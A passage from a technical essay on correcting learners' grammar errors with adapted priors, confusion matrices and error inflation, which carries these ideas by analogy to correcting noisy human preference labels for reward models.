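The errors are very unevenly distributed. When "on" is correct, learners mistakenly write "in" 38 times as often as "by". The table applies the same error rates to every sentence in which "on" is correct, whether the phrase is "on Monday" or "on the table". This leaves out a great deal but keeps the number of cells small.

A program correcting an essay needs the probabilities in the other direction, because it starts from the word the learner wrote, such as "on", and has to estimate which word is correct. These probabilities can be calculated by dividing the same counts by the number of times learners wrote each word. The two directions can give very different figures. Learners write "on" in only 4.0% of the cases where "in" is correct, but "in" is correct more than three times as often as "on". This produces some 250 mistaken uses of "on",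 about 13% of the 1,897 times that learners wrote it.

### Replacing the prior

Rozovskaya and Roth put these probabilities into a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that scores each candidate word separately. For a candidate p in a context S, the score is

g(S, p) = log prior(p) + Σ log P(f | p).

The prior is the probability of the candidate before the model uses the context. The sum runs over the features f of the context, which here are short word sequences such as "a passion _" and "passion _ what". P(f | p) is the probability of finding that feature around the word p in native text. The model is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another, given the candidate. It chooses the candidate with the highest score.

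In the ordinary version, the prior is the candidate's relative frequency in native text, so it is the same whatever the learner wrote. The adapted version replaces it with

prior(p, s) = C(s, p) / C(s),

where s is the word the learner wrote, C(s) is the number of times learners wrote s in the annotated sample, and C(s, p) is the number of those times that p was correct. Nothing else in the score changes.

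| Candidate | Prior from native text | Adapted prior, learner wrote "on" | Adapted prior, learner wrote "by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 0.04 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| by | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.928 |
| in | 0.15 | 0.139 | 0.013 |
| of | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| on | 0.07 | 0.817 | 0.006 |
| with | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

When a learner has written "on", the native priors favor "in" by 0.15 to 0.07, or about two to one, because "in" is a more common word. The model will therefore replace "on" with "in" unless the context is at least twice as probable with "on". The adapted priors are 0.817 for "on" and 0.139 for "in". They favor "on" by about six to one, so the model changes it to "in" only if the context is more than about six times as probable with "in".

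Changing "on" to "of" requires much stronger evidence. "Of" is the most common preposition in native text, but learners rarely write "on" when they need "of", so the context would have to be 163 times as probable with "of" as with "on". If "in" and "of" each make the context ten times as probable as "on" does, the adapted model accepts "in" and rejects "of", a distinction that a single confidence threshold could not make.

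Bayes' rule justifies the replacement only if, for a given correct word, the learner's choice does not depend on the rest of the sentence. If learners wrote "in" for "on" mainly before days of the week, a system using the adapted prior would correct "in Monday" too rarely and "in" elsewhere too often. The method therefore accounts for how error rates vary with the correct word, but averages over how they vary with the rest of the context.

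The model uses the prior only when it scores candidates, so the program can swap in a new one without retraining. The context probabilities, which took billions of examples to estimate, stay the same. Researchers working on word senses had already adjusted priors in a similar way for texts in which some senses were more common. In grammar correction, one classifier can serve many groups of writers, with a small table of priors for each group. Rozovskaya and Roth made such a table for Chinese speakers. When the writer chose "on", the prior was 0.70 for "on" and 0.10 for "at". The table came from only 953 prepositions, so its individual entries are rough.

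### Results for articles, prepositions and verbs

To test the adapted priors, Rozovskaya and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the web collection and applied them to errors in articles, prepositions, and verb agreement (such as "he give" for "he gives"). They estimated the priors once from all 1,000 training essays and once from 100 of them, about 40,000 words. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the estimated number of errors in the 100 essays, which is a tenth of the total for all 1,000.

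| Error type | Native text only | Priors from 100 essays | Priors from 1,000 essays | Errors in 100 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 33.64 | 35.17 | 35.06 | 290 |
| Prepositions | 28.16 | 30.69 | 30.23 | 290 |
| Verb agreement | 37.00 | 39.20 | 40.30 | 50 |

Adaptation with 100 essays raised the score by 1.5 to 2.5 points. For articles and prepositions, ten times as much annotation brought no further gain. Verb agreement did benefit, because learners got only 1.4% of these verbs wrong, compared with 4.8% of articles and 9.0% of prepositions. The number of errors in the sample therefore matters more than the number of words. Across all 1,000 essays, "were" was correct 157 times and learners wrote "was" instead about ten times, so a sample of 100 essays would contain that error about once.

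The scores are low in absolute terms. The test essays contained 750 preposition errors. The model adapted on 100 essays made about 716 changes, of which 225 matched the annotator's correction, while the unadapted model made about 734 changes, of which 209 matched. Both had a precision of around 30%, well below the 50% that the error-rate formula requires for an improvement, so applying all their changes automatically would probably have made the essays worse. Rozovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that F1 does not show whether a system improves the text.

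The 2011 experiments give some evidence on that question, because Rozovskaya and Roth also chose the confidence threshold that gave each model its best accuracy. Learners had used 93.44% of the prepositions correctly. The unadapted model raised this to 93.54%, removing about 1.5% of the errors, and the adapted model raised it to 93.93%, removing about 7.5%. However, the researchers had first dropped every error that occurred only once in the data, which was 23% of all errors. This helped the adapted model, because it couldn't have learned to correct those errors from a small sample.

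Some of the changes that counted as wrong were also acceptable English. The annotators of the exam essays recorded only one correct answer for each preposition, although a sentence often allows several. Rozovskaya and colleagues took 200 cases in which the adapted model's first choice differed from the annotator's word, and one of the researchers judged the model's top three candidates. In 14.3% of cases, at least two of the three were acceptable. They also rescored the test, counting a correction as right if the annotator's word was anywhere in the top three. Precision rose from 28% to 44% for the unadapted model and from 31% to 60% for the adapted one, although the adapted model's recall was lower (38%, against 43%). The adapted priors seem to have improved the whole ranking of candidates as well as the first choice.

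### Whose errors to count

Learners carry over habits from their first language. A Chinese speaker might write "congratulations to this achievement", and a Russian speaker "congratulations with this achievement". Russian has no articles, and Russian speakers got 7.7% of English articles wrong in the exam essays, compared with 2.8% for Spanish speakers. A table of errors from one group may therefore fit another group poorly.

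Rozovskaya and colleagues tested this on writers from 11 first-language groups. They estimated each group's priors twice, once from other essays by the same group and once from essays by the other ten groups, using the same amount of data each time. The table gives the F1 scores, with the relative gain over the unadapted model in brackets.

| Error type | Native text only | Priors from other groups | Priors from the writer's own group |
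|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 33.47 | 35.28 (5.4%) | 36.20 (8.2%) |
| Prepositions | 21.19 | 23.63 (11.5%) | 24.25 (14.4%) |
| Verb agreement | 35.32 | 37.44 (6.0%) | 38.80 (9.9%) |

Error statistics from the wrong groups still provided 60–80% of the gain. Much of what the priors capture is common to all learners, such as the fact that the writer's word is usually right.

A group's own statistics helped only when there were enough of them. For verb agreement, all six groups with more than 40 errors in the data did better with their own priors, and all five with fewer did better with priors from the other groups. For prepositions, which have a larger table to fill, the four groups with the most errors (229 or more) did better with their own priors, but only one of the other seven did. The researchers recommend at least 200 errors for prepositions. At the error rate in the training essays,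 that takes about 27,000 words of annotated text. (The article's own estimate of 2,000 words appears to be a slip, since by its stated assumptions they would contain only about 20 errors.)

For articles, the researchers suggest that groups with more unusual errors gain more from their own priors. Sample size does not explain the results, since even groups with plenty of data sometimes gained little. An unnecessary "the" accounted for 30.5% of Greek speakers' article errors, compared with 19.9% for other learners, and their own priors raised the score by 5.3% over the general ones. Russian speakers' errors were closer to the average, and their gain was 1.4%. A comparison of Japanese and Thai speakers' verb errors showed the same pattern. But the researchers picked these four cases because their gains differed, so the explanation still needs to be tested on the remaining groups.

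A group with too few annotated essays can use priors estimated from a similar group's essays. The researchers paired Russian with Polish and Spanish with Italian, and estimated each group's priors from its partner's essays. On average across the four languages, the partner's priors raised the preposition score from 22.40 to 25.43, almost as much as the group's own priors (26.01). The same amount of data from unrelated languages raised it only to 23.62. For articles, the partner's priors did slightly better than the group's own (33.11 against 32.90).

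## Artificial errors and error inflation

Adapted priors work because a Naive Bayes classifier keeps the prior separate from the context. A discriminative classifier has no separate prior to adapt, because it learns from examples which features of a sentence predict which word and stores everything in a single set of weights. To give such a classifier the same error statistics, Rozovskaya and colleagues changed its training data by inserting errors into correct text at the rates they had counted in learners' essays.

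Their discriminative classifier is an averaged perceptron. It scores each candidate word by summing the weights of the sentence's features and chooses the word with the highest total. Whenever it chooses wrongly, training raises the weights that support the right word and lowers those that support the wrong one. The final weights are averages over the training run. A perceptron can use overlapping clues, such as several neighbouring words, the main noun after a preposition, or the subject of a verb. With the same data and features, it usually does better than Naive Bayes.

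### Errors at natural rates

In native text, the writer's word is always correct. A perceptron given the writer's word as a feature would learn to copy it and never correct anything, so the training text needs some errors.

For each preposition in the native text, the program finds that preposition's row in the confusion matrix and draws a word at random with the probabilities in that row. "On" stays "on" with probability 0.852 and becomes "in" with probability 0.076, so "The book is on the table" might become "The book is in the table". The rest of the sentence doesn't change. The perceptron then receives "in" as the writer's word and "on" as the right answer. A few thousand annotated prepositions thus yield millions of training examples with known corrections. Other researchers had trained on artificial errors since 2003, and Rozovskaya and Roth proposed in 2010 to draw them from learners'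 error statistics.

This first version found very few errors. With 5 million native prepositions and statistics from about 3,000 learner prepositions, recall was 7.33%, compared with 22.80% for a perceptron trained on native text alone. F1 fell from 24.32 to 12.27. (The article's own precision and recall give 12.97, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The cause is that learners make few errors. At natural rates the program turned only 7.2% of the training prepositions into errors, so the writer's word was the right answer in 92.8% of examples. No feature of the context predicts the answer nearly as well, so the perceptron learned to rely on the writer's word almost regardless of context. It changed only about 98 of the 7,927 prepositions in the test essays, and 55 of these changes matched the annotator's correction.

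Whether such low recall is a failure depends on what the program is for. Its precision was 56%, above the 50% needed to improve a text. Theory predicts this result, because a model with accurate error rates changes the writer's word only when another is more probable, which minimises the total number of mistakes. The perceptron trained on native text alone made about 656 changes, of which 171 were right, so applying all of them would have made the essays worse. Rozovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for accuracy pushes a system towards low recall. But a learner who wants to review possible errors gets little from a program that finds only one in fourteen.

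### The inflation algorithm

To raise recall, the researchers made errors more common in the training text than in real essays, a method they call error inflation. According to *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Neural Grammatical Error Detection* (2016), they used it in their entry to a 2012 competition on correcting English, and another team applied a similar method to Japanese that year.

The algorithm takes a constant C between 0 and 1. For each correct word, let q be the probability in the confusion matrix that learners write it correctly. The algorithm multiplies this probability by C and shares the freed probability among the errors in their old proportions. Each error probability therefore grows by the factor

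k = (1 − Cq) / (1 − q).

With C = 1, k is also 1 and errors occur at their natural rates. For "on", q is 0.852, so setting C = 0.8 lowers the probability of keeping "on" to 0.682 and raises k to 0.318/0.148, or about 2.15.

| Word inserted when "on" is correct | Natural rate | Inflated rate, C = 0.8 | Share of all errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.852 | 0.682 | – |
| in | 0.076 | 0.164 | 51% |
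| for | 0.020 | 0.043 | 14% |
| of | 0.014 | 0.030 | 9% |
| at | 0.012 | 0.026 | 8% |
| any other | 0.026 | 0.056 | 18% |

Across all prepositions, C = 0.8 raises the share of artificial errors from 7.2% to 25.8%, and C = 0.5 raises it to 53.6%. The researchers chose C by trying values on a tenth of the training data. When the error statistics came from 100 essays, the best values were 0.80 for articles and prepositions and 0.85 for verb agreement.

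### What inflation does to the odds

Suppose a learner wrote the word s, and a is a possible correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that s is right rather than a are

[P(wrote s | s correct) / P(wrote s | a correct)] × [P(s | context) / P(a | context)].

Inflation does not change the second ratio, which comes from the native text. It multiplies the numerator of the first ratio by C and the denominator by k, the factor for errors made when a is correct. This multiplies the odds in favor of the writer's word by C/k.

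Suppose a learner wrote "in" and the alternative is "on". At natural rates the first ratio is 0.924/0.076, or 12.2, so the context must favor "on" by more than 12.2 to one before the model changes the word. With C = 0.8, C/k is 0.8/2.15, or 0.37, which lowers the required odds to 4.5 to one. The model then changes "in" to "on" whenever the true probability of "on", weighed against "in" alone, exceeds 27%. A programmer could get the same decision from a model trained at natural rates by lowering its threshold from 50% to 27%.

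This derivation assumes that the classifier learns the correct odds from its training data, which a perceptron does only roughly. Like the adapted priors, it also ignores any effect of the rest of the sentence on learners' errors.

Inflation lowers the threshold more for some alternatives than for others. Learners rarely make a mistake when "of" is correct (q = 0.974), so inflation multiplies its few errors by 8.5, compared with 2.15 for "on". For a learner who wrote "in", the evidence needed to change it to "of" drops from 103:1 to about 10:1. "Of" requires 8.4 times as much evidence as "on" at natural error rates, but only 2.1 times as much after inflation.

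The method preserves the proportions among the wrong words that learners write for one correct word. Rozovskaya and colleagues describe this as preserving the distribution among likely corrections, but the method weakens the statistical evidence about which correction a given wrong word needs. Multiplying every error in the matrix by the same factor would avoid this weakening, at least until some row ran out of correct examples to convert.

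Error inflation also worsens calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A model that trains on text in which 26% of prepositions are wrong will overestimate the chance of error in essays where 9% are wrong. Dividing its odds by C/k would correct the estimates, but it would also cancel the inflation. Miscalibration mattered little to the researchers because perceptron scores are not probabilities, but it matters more when a model's output will be read as a probability.

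One practical reason to inflate errors rather than just lower the threshold is that inflation gives the perceptron more errors to learn from, about 1.3 million among 5 million prepositions instead of 360,000. Rozovskaya and colleagues tuned a threshold for the perceptron trained on native text alone, so the comparison with that model is fair. But they do not report results for a model trained at the natural error rate with a lower threshold, which would show how much the additional errors contribute.

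### Results for the perceptron

The table compares three ways to train the perceptron. Both adapted versions use error statistics from the same 100 essays. The last column gives F0.5, calculated here from the precision and recall. F0.5 weights precision twice as heavily as recall, and a major grammar correction competition adopted it in 2014.

| Error type | Training text | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
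|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | native only | 26.72 | 36.80 | 30.96 | 28.3 |
| Articles | errors at natural rates | 43.91 | 15.66 | 23.08 | 32.3 |
| Articles | inflated, C = 0.80 | 28.73 | 41.60 | 33.99 | 30.6 |
| Prepositions | native only | 26.07 | 22.80 | 24.32 | 25.3 |
| Prepositions | errors at natural rates | 56.12 | 7.33 | 12.27 | 24.1 |
| Prepositions | inflated, C = 0.80 | 31.27 | 22.27 | 26.01 | 28.9 |
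| Verb agreement | native only | 36.43 | 34.31 | 35.34 | 36.0 |
| Verb agreement | errors at natural rates | 48.28 | 30.66 | 37.50 | 43.3 |
| Verb agreement | inflated, C = 0.85 | 33.00 | 72.99 | 45.45 | 37.1 |

Inflation produced the best F1 for all three error types. For prepositions, the model trained with inflation found about as many errors as the perceptron trained on native text alone and raised fewer false alarms, about 367 compared with 485. For verb agreement, the gain came from recall. The model trained with inflation corrected 100 of the 137 errors in the test essays, compared with 47 for the native-only model, but it also made more wrong changes, about 203 compared with about 82.

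The result depends on the measure. By F0.5, errors at natural rates did better than inflated ones for both articles and verb agreement. The researchers had tuned C for F1, which puts inflation at a disadvantage in this comparison, and a value of C between those tested might do better than either. Still, these results support only the conclusion that natural rates fail when the user wants most of the errors found.

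Adaptation seems to have improved the perceptron's other suggestions too. When Rozovskaya and colleagues counted a preposition as correct if the annotator's word was among the top three candidates, precision rose from 31.84% for the native-only perceptron to 72.70% for an adapted one with C = 0.5, while recall fell from 41.60% to 38.00%. One of the researchers then examined 200 cases in which the adapted model's first choice differed from the annotator's word, and in 94% of them found at least one acceptable preposition among the top three.

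The perceptron results do not show whether artificial errors work better than adapted priors. The adapted Naive Bayes classifier scored higher on prepositions (30.69), but it had about 4,000 times as much native text. The perceptron did better on verb agreement (45.45 against 39.20), probably because it could use the verb's subject even when it was several words away. But artificial errors are less flexible, since each new group of writers requires new training text and a new classifier.

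### How much of each kind of data

Rozovskaya and colleagues also varied the amounts of native and learner data for prepositions. The table gives the perceptron's F1 scores. In the top row, the perceptron trained directly on annotated learner text. In the other rows, the learner text supplied only error statistics.

| Native prepositions | No learner data | 3,000 learner prepositions | 32,000 learner prepositions |
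|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.62 | 26.73 |
| 1 million | 22.01 | 23.92 | 23.30 |
| 5 million | 24.32 | 26.01 | 26.62 |
| 13 million | 26.43 | 29.48 | 29.73 |

Training on 3,000 learner prepositions alone scores 14.62, training on 13 million native ones alone scores 26.43, and training on both scores 29.48. With the 13 million native examples included, ten times as much annotation adds only 0.25 points, similar to the result with the adapted priors.

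In the 32,000-preposition column, training directly on the learner text gives 26.73, more than the adapted models reach with 1 million native examples and about the same as with 5 million. The researchers do not discuss this weakness of the adapted models, which reduce the annotated text to a table of error rates and discard the information in the sentences around the errors. This loss is small when annotation is scarce, but with 32,000 annotated examples, it takes a very large amount of native text to make up for it.

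### Artificial errors for neural systems

Classifiers of this kind correct one type of error at a time. From about 2014, researchers increasingly treated correction as translation from incorrect into correct English, which handles every type at once but needs far more annotated text. On the test set of the 2014 competition, a translation system trained on 1.2 million words of learner text scored 28.25 (F0.5), while a set of classifiers using the same text scored 43.11. The best translation system at the time scored 49.49, with the help of a corpus of about 30 million words from a language-learning website.

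Artificial errors were one way to supply the missing text. Felice and Yuan (2014) made error rates depend on context, such as the type of noun near a preposition. This addresses the main simplification in the confusion matrix, but Rozovskaya and colleagues point out that Felice and Yuan reported no improvement over training on natural errors. Their method also covered only five types of error. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017) extended the approach to all types by training a translation system in reverse, from correct to incorrect text. The paper also notes that the owner of a confidential corpus could contribute its error statistics this way without releasing the essays.

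*An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction* (Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) compared realistic and crude artificial errors. The realistic ones came from back-translation, in which a model trained on learner text turns correct sentences into incorrect ones. The crude method produced text no learner would write, by replacing half of all words with a blank marker, deleting 15%, inserting a random word after another 15%, and leaving 20% unchanged.

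Without further changes, back-translated errors made the corrector perform worse than it did with no artificial data. Kiyono and colleagues attribute this to the reverse model introducing too few errors, much as the perceptron received too few at natural rates. Their remedy, which resembles inflation, was to add random noise to the reverse model's scores so that it chose unlikely words more often.

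Which of the two kinds of artificial error helped more depended on the training schedule. When the researchers mixed 1.4 million artificial pairs with about 560,000 genuine ones, the crude errors gave an F0.5 of 41.4 and the noisy back-translated ones 39.7, compared with 38.8 for genuine data alone. When they trained on 14 million artificial pairs first and on the genuine pairs afterwards, back-translation scored 44.5 and crude noise 42.0. Going from 1.4 to 14 million back-translated pairs added 3.4 points when those pairs came first but nothing when they were mixed in, apparently because the genuine pairs then made up too little of the mixture. Training first on 70 million back-translated pairs raised the score to 45.9.

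### Does the mix of errors have to be realistic?

In *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2021) controlled the mix of errors directly. Their reverse model receives a correct sentence and one of 25 error-type labels. It changes "There were a lot of sheep" to "There were a lot of sheeps" when given the label for noun inflection. Without labels, such models tend to produce simple, repetitive errors.

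In one experiment, researchers took about 60,000 corrected sentences, discarded the learners' versions and generated new errors in their place. The genuine errors raised a corrector's F0.5 from 33.7 to 50.4. Artificial errors raised it to at most 42.4 without labels and to as much as 48.0 with them, which is about 86% of the gain from the genuine errors. The method still required a lot of annotation, because the reverse model had learned from 1.9 million annotated sentence pairs. The researchers also took the mix of error types from the same sentences on which they measured the score.

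They then tested whether the mix of artificial errors should match the mix that the writers make. They used the reverse model to generate errors in the proportions made by learners at three levels or by native speakers, and trained the corrector on each version in turn. The table gives F0.5 on separate texts by each group.

| Error mix taken from | Basic learners | Intermediate learners | Advanced learners | Native speakers |
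|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic learners | 47.4 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Intermediate learners | 47.1 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Advanced learners | 47.1 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Native speakers | 47.8 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Genuine errors, mixed levels | 50.3 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 42.1 |

Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that the right mix of error types is crucial for correcting native speakers, because the native mix beat the learner mixes on native text by almost four points and also beat genuine errors. But the native mix also did best on every group of learners, beating the advanced learners' own mix by 5.7 points, and matching the mix to the writers can't explain that. The native mix, which has more spelling and punctuation errors, may be better training material. With about 500 sentences in each test set, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

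The mix of error types mattered less in a much larger experiment. Stahlberg and Kumar inserted errors into 200 million web sentences, trained correctors on them, and then fine-tuned the correctors on genuine learner text. Matching the test data's proportions of error types gave an F0.5 of 54.7. An unrealistic mix with all 25 types equally common gave 54.5, and errors generated without type labels gave 51.4. The researchers infer that variety matters more than a realistic distribution when training on artificial errors. Fine-tuning on genuine errors could also have taught the correctors the natural proportions, so the artificial text would only have needed to include each type often enough.

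This final system also adjusted the balance between precision and recall after training, by applying a tuned multiplier to the score for leaving a sentence unchanged. The best multiplier was about 1 (no adjustment) on two test sets and about 2 on a third. Changing the multiplier, like changing a threshold, requires no new training text.

### Errors written by language models

Language models can now write the artificial errors. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models based on Meta's Llama 2 to produce human-like errors in German, Ukrainian and Estonian. Correctors trained with these errors beat the previous best systems by 0.8 to 6 points of F0.5. The correctors were also Llama models, so the gain reflects a stronger corrector as well as the artificial errors. *Improving Grammatical Error Correction via Contextual Data Augmentation*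 (2024) instead took error patterns from about 30,000 annotated sentences and had a language model write new sentences around them. This preserves the original distribution of errors while varying the contexts.

When a language model is only prompted to insert errors, the proportions of error types depend on the model. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) created data for a mobile keyboard corrector by having a language model insert errors into clean messages and describe each one. Of these errors, 52% involved verbs, 15% missing words, 10% plurals and 5% capital letters. The developers used the descriptions to confirm that every error type in an existing list appeared. This checks variety, but not whether the proportions match the errors people make when typing.

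Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether the proportions matter is mostly indirect. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) trained a corrector on 10 million artificially corrupted Wikipedia sentences and suggests that one possible reason for its success is that the artificial errors were distributed similarly to real ones. *Towards the Development of Balanced Synthetic Data for Correcting Grammatical Errors* (2025) made a more controlled comparison in Arabic. It took the correct sentences from an earlier artificial dataset, then used one model to predict which errors suited each sentence and another to write them. The paper reports better correction, especially with a stronger pre-trained corrector, so the new errors may not account for all the improvement.

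Realism appears to help in the related task of automatically scoring learners' essays. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write essays with the errors marked. Given enough data, scorers trained on these essays generally did better than scorers trained on ordinary artificial essays, and on one corpus they matched or slightly beat scorers trained on real ones. The types of error were broadly realistic, but their overall frequency was not. Realism is especially likely to help in essay scoring because errors help determine the score.

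The overall error rate can be chosen separately from the proportions of error types, just as C is separate from the confusion matrix. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* notes that correctors are sensitive to differences in the overall error rate, and that work on English had improved its results by removing some artificial sentences to adjust that rate. A survey, *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), lists several methods for reducing the mismatch in error frequency between training and use, including one for texts with few errors. To test language models, *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) inserts four kinds of error in the proportions found in learner corpora, but sets the overall rate at 5, 10, 20 or 30% of words.

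Even artificial errors that closely match real ones may not teach the intended skill. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted errors into worked reasoning to train language models to notice and repair their own mistakes. The researchers sampled 10,000 artificial errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and these samples included nearly all of the model's actual mistakes. Training used about 100,000 incorrect steps, yet the models did not learn to correct themselves. This result does not contradict the earlier gains, because repairing one's own reasoning is a different task from correcting someone else's grammar.

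Large language models tend to overcorrect, which is the opposite of the problem that error inflation was meant to solve. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) first makes a language model overcorrect, which finds many errors at low precision, and then removes the unnecessary changes in a second step. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini to do the second step, recall rose again, precision fell, and the overall score got worse. A corrector that starts from such a model needs more examples of correct text to leave unchanged, which means a lower error rate in the training data.

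## What changes when the errors are in preference labels

The grammar methods need a record of what people chose, a small sample of what they should have chosen, and a large supply of correct examples. Each of these has a counterpart in preference data.

| Grammar correction | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| The word the learner wrote | The annotator's verdict |
| The correct word | The true preference |
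| The surrounding sentence | The prompt and its two responses |
| Native text | Comparisons whose better response is known |
| Annotated learner essays | Comparisons labelled by both ordinary annotators and a trusted source |

MultiPref comes close to the annotated essays because it has both crowdworker and expert verdicts on every comparison. But about 26% of its verdicts are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, and a learner's choice of preposition has no equivalent of a tie.

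This correspondence is an untested analogy. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that applied adapted priors, errors drawn from a confusion matrix, or error inflation to a reward model. The argument that these methods would transfer therefore has to rest on a comparison of the two problems. The calculations below use the invented error rates from the length example, so they only illustrate the reasoning.

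### Correcting the labels before training

A grammar system receives the writer's word as input every time it runs. A reward model scores new responses that no annotator has judged, so it has no verdict to which an adapted prior could apply. The prior can instead go into a label corrector, a model that estimates the true preference from a comparison and an annotator's verdict. The developer runs the corrector over the cheap labels and trains the reward model on its estimates.

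Like the adapted Naive Bayes classifier, the corrector combines two estimates. A content model looks only at the prompt and the responses and estimates which response is better. The error statistics then give the probability of the annotator's verdict in either case:

odds(shorter better, given verdict) = odds(shorter better, from content) × P(verdict | shorter better) / P(verdict | longer better).

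In the length example, annotators err 10% of the time when the longer response is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is. Suppose the content model gives the shorter response a 0.70 chance of being better, which is odds of 2.33. If the annotator picks the longer response, the corrector multiplies these odds by 0.60/0.90, and the chance that the shorter response is better falls only to 0.61. If the annotator picks the shorter response, the corrector multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.10, and the chance rises to 0.90.

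| Annotator picks | Chance that shorter is better, using the 10% and 60% rates | Same, using the overall rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Shorter response | 0.90 | 0.81 |

These annotators often choose the longer response even when it is worse, so a vote for it is weak evidence, and a vote for the shorter response is stronger evidence. The corrector therefore overrules a vote for the longer response when the content model gives the shorter one more than a 60% chance of being better, but overrules a vote for the shorter one only when the content model gives the longer one more than an 80% chance. With a single error rate of 35%, the threshold would be 65% in both directions.

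The reward model can train directly on the corrected probability. For a comparison corrected to 0.61, the loss is −0.61 log σ(m) − 0.39 log σ(−m), where m is the margin in favour of the shorter response. This keeps the corrector's uncertainty, which rounding the probability to 0 or 1 would discard.

Grammar classifiers could learn from error-free native text, but a content model trained on the annotators' verdicts would already have their bias toward length. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a crude corrector trained this way. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then reversed every label that the model contradicted. This reversed 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Language models trained directly on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals, which the researchers take as evidence that the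 procedure corrected more labels than it spoiled.

The same procedure would fail in the length example. A reward model trained on those verdicts always scores the longer response higher, so its ranking is wrong according to the 25% of labels that favour the shorter one. Four-fifths of those labels are correct, so reversing all of them would raise the overall error rate from 35% to 50%. Every label would then match the biased model's ranking.

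A small set of trusted labels can help train a model to correct noisy ones. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019), one model corrects the noisy labels, a second trains on the corrected labels, and the first is updated to improve the second's performance on trusted examples. The trusted and noisy labels need not cover the same examples, so a developer would not have to label the same comparisons twice. However, this is a general method for classifiers and was not designed for preferences.

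A label corrector is also harder to reuse than adapted priors, which needed no retraining for a new group of writers. When the annotators change, a developer has to correct the labels again and train a new reward model.

### Two flip rates are too few

The confusion matrix for 12 prepositions contains 132 error rates, and the one for articles contains six. A comparison has only two answers, so its matrix has two flip rates: how often annotators choose response 2 when response 1 is better, and the reverse. Shuffling the order of the responses makes the two rates equal. In the length example, both become 35%, and the matrix describes only random error.

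The useful rows in that example are "longer is better" and "shorter is better". Prepositions come already sorted into kinds, but a developer has to sort comparisons by some feature of the pair before the error statistics reveal anything. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form. It replaces the constant flip rate in the formula for random error with a function N of the two items, so that

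p_observed = (1 − N)p + N(1 − p).

The items there are trajectories, records of how an agent behaved, but the formula applies equally to written responses.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) instead describes errors as an addition to the margin. Each annotator k has a number θₖ for each feature, such as length. If only one response has the feature, the annotator acts as though its score were higher by θₖ. In MultiPref, when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of judgments. If quality were equal on average in those comparisons, this would correspond to a θ of about 1.

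An added bias affects close comparisons most. With θ = 1, an even split becomes 73 to 27 in favor of the longer response, while a longer response that unbiased annotators would choose 10% of the time is chosen 23% of the time. In the length example, by contrast, the flip rate is 60% for every comparison where the shorter response is better, whether the difference is obvious or subtle. Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these two descriptions, and trusted labels on both close and clear comparisons could show where.

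### Errors that are not rare

Learners got 1.4% of verb agreements and 9.0% of prepositions wrong. Figures for preference labels are much higher, but they mostly measure disagreement rather than error. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which human labellers disagreed around 25% of the time. Yeh and colleagues consider about 26% of the labels in Anthropic-HH doubtful. The true error rate could be well below a quarter and still exceed the learners' error rates.

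Error inflation solved a problem caused by the rarity of errors. The writer's word was nearly always right, so the perceptron copied it. Preference labels that are right 65% of the time favor copying much less strongly. If the errors are random, a corrector needs odds of only 1.9 to one from the content to overrule an annotator, compared with 12.2 to one to change a learner's "in" to "on".

Frequent errors also reduce the number of examples needed to collect error statistics. Rozovskaya and colleagues recommended 200 errors for preposition priors, which take about 2,200 prepositions to collect at a 9% error rate. At a 35% error rate, about 570 comparisons with trusted labels would contain as many errors. Sorting the errors by several features would quickly eliminate that advantage.

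Label errors become rare again when annotators look for uncommon flaws. Suppose that in 2% of comparisons the more polished of two programs has a hidden security hole, and annotators miss it 60% of the time. Only 1.2% of all labels are wrong for this reason, so a corrector trained on a representative sample would learn to accept nearly every label. Adding comparisons with such holes would give it more errors to learn from, much as inflation did for the perceptron. Its probabilities would then need adjusting back to the natural rate.

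Increasing the errors in a reward model's labels has a different effect from increasing the errors in grammar correction data. In grammar correction, the artificial errors go into the input and the target stays correct. A reward model's input doesn't include the preference label, so flipping a label makes the target wrong.

Suppose error-free annotators would choose one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. With a flip rate of 0.25, annotators choose it 70% of the time and the fitted margin is 0.85. Raising the flip rate to 0.40 lowers the percentage to 58% and the fitted margin to 0.32. As with any random error, the ordering of the responses stays the same, so the extra errors don't remove any bias.

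Keeping the proportions among kinds of error, as the grammar method does, can make the reward model worse. Multiplying both error rates in the length example by 1.5 would raise them to 15% and 90%. The reward model would then favour the longer response by 1.7 when it is better and by 2.2 when it is worse.

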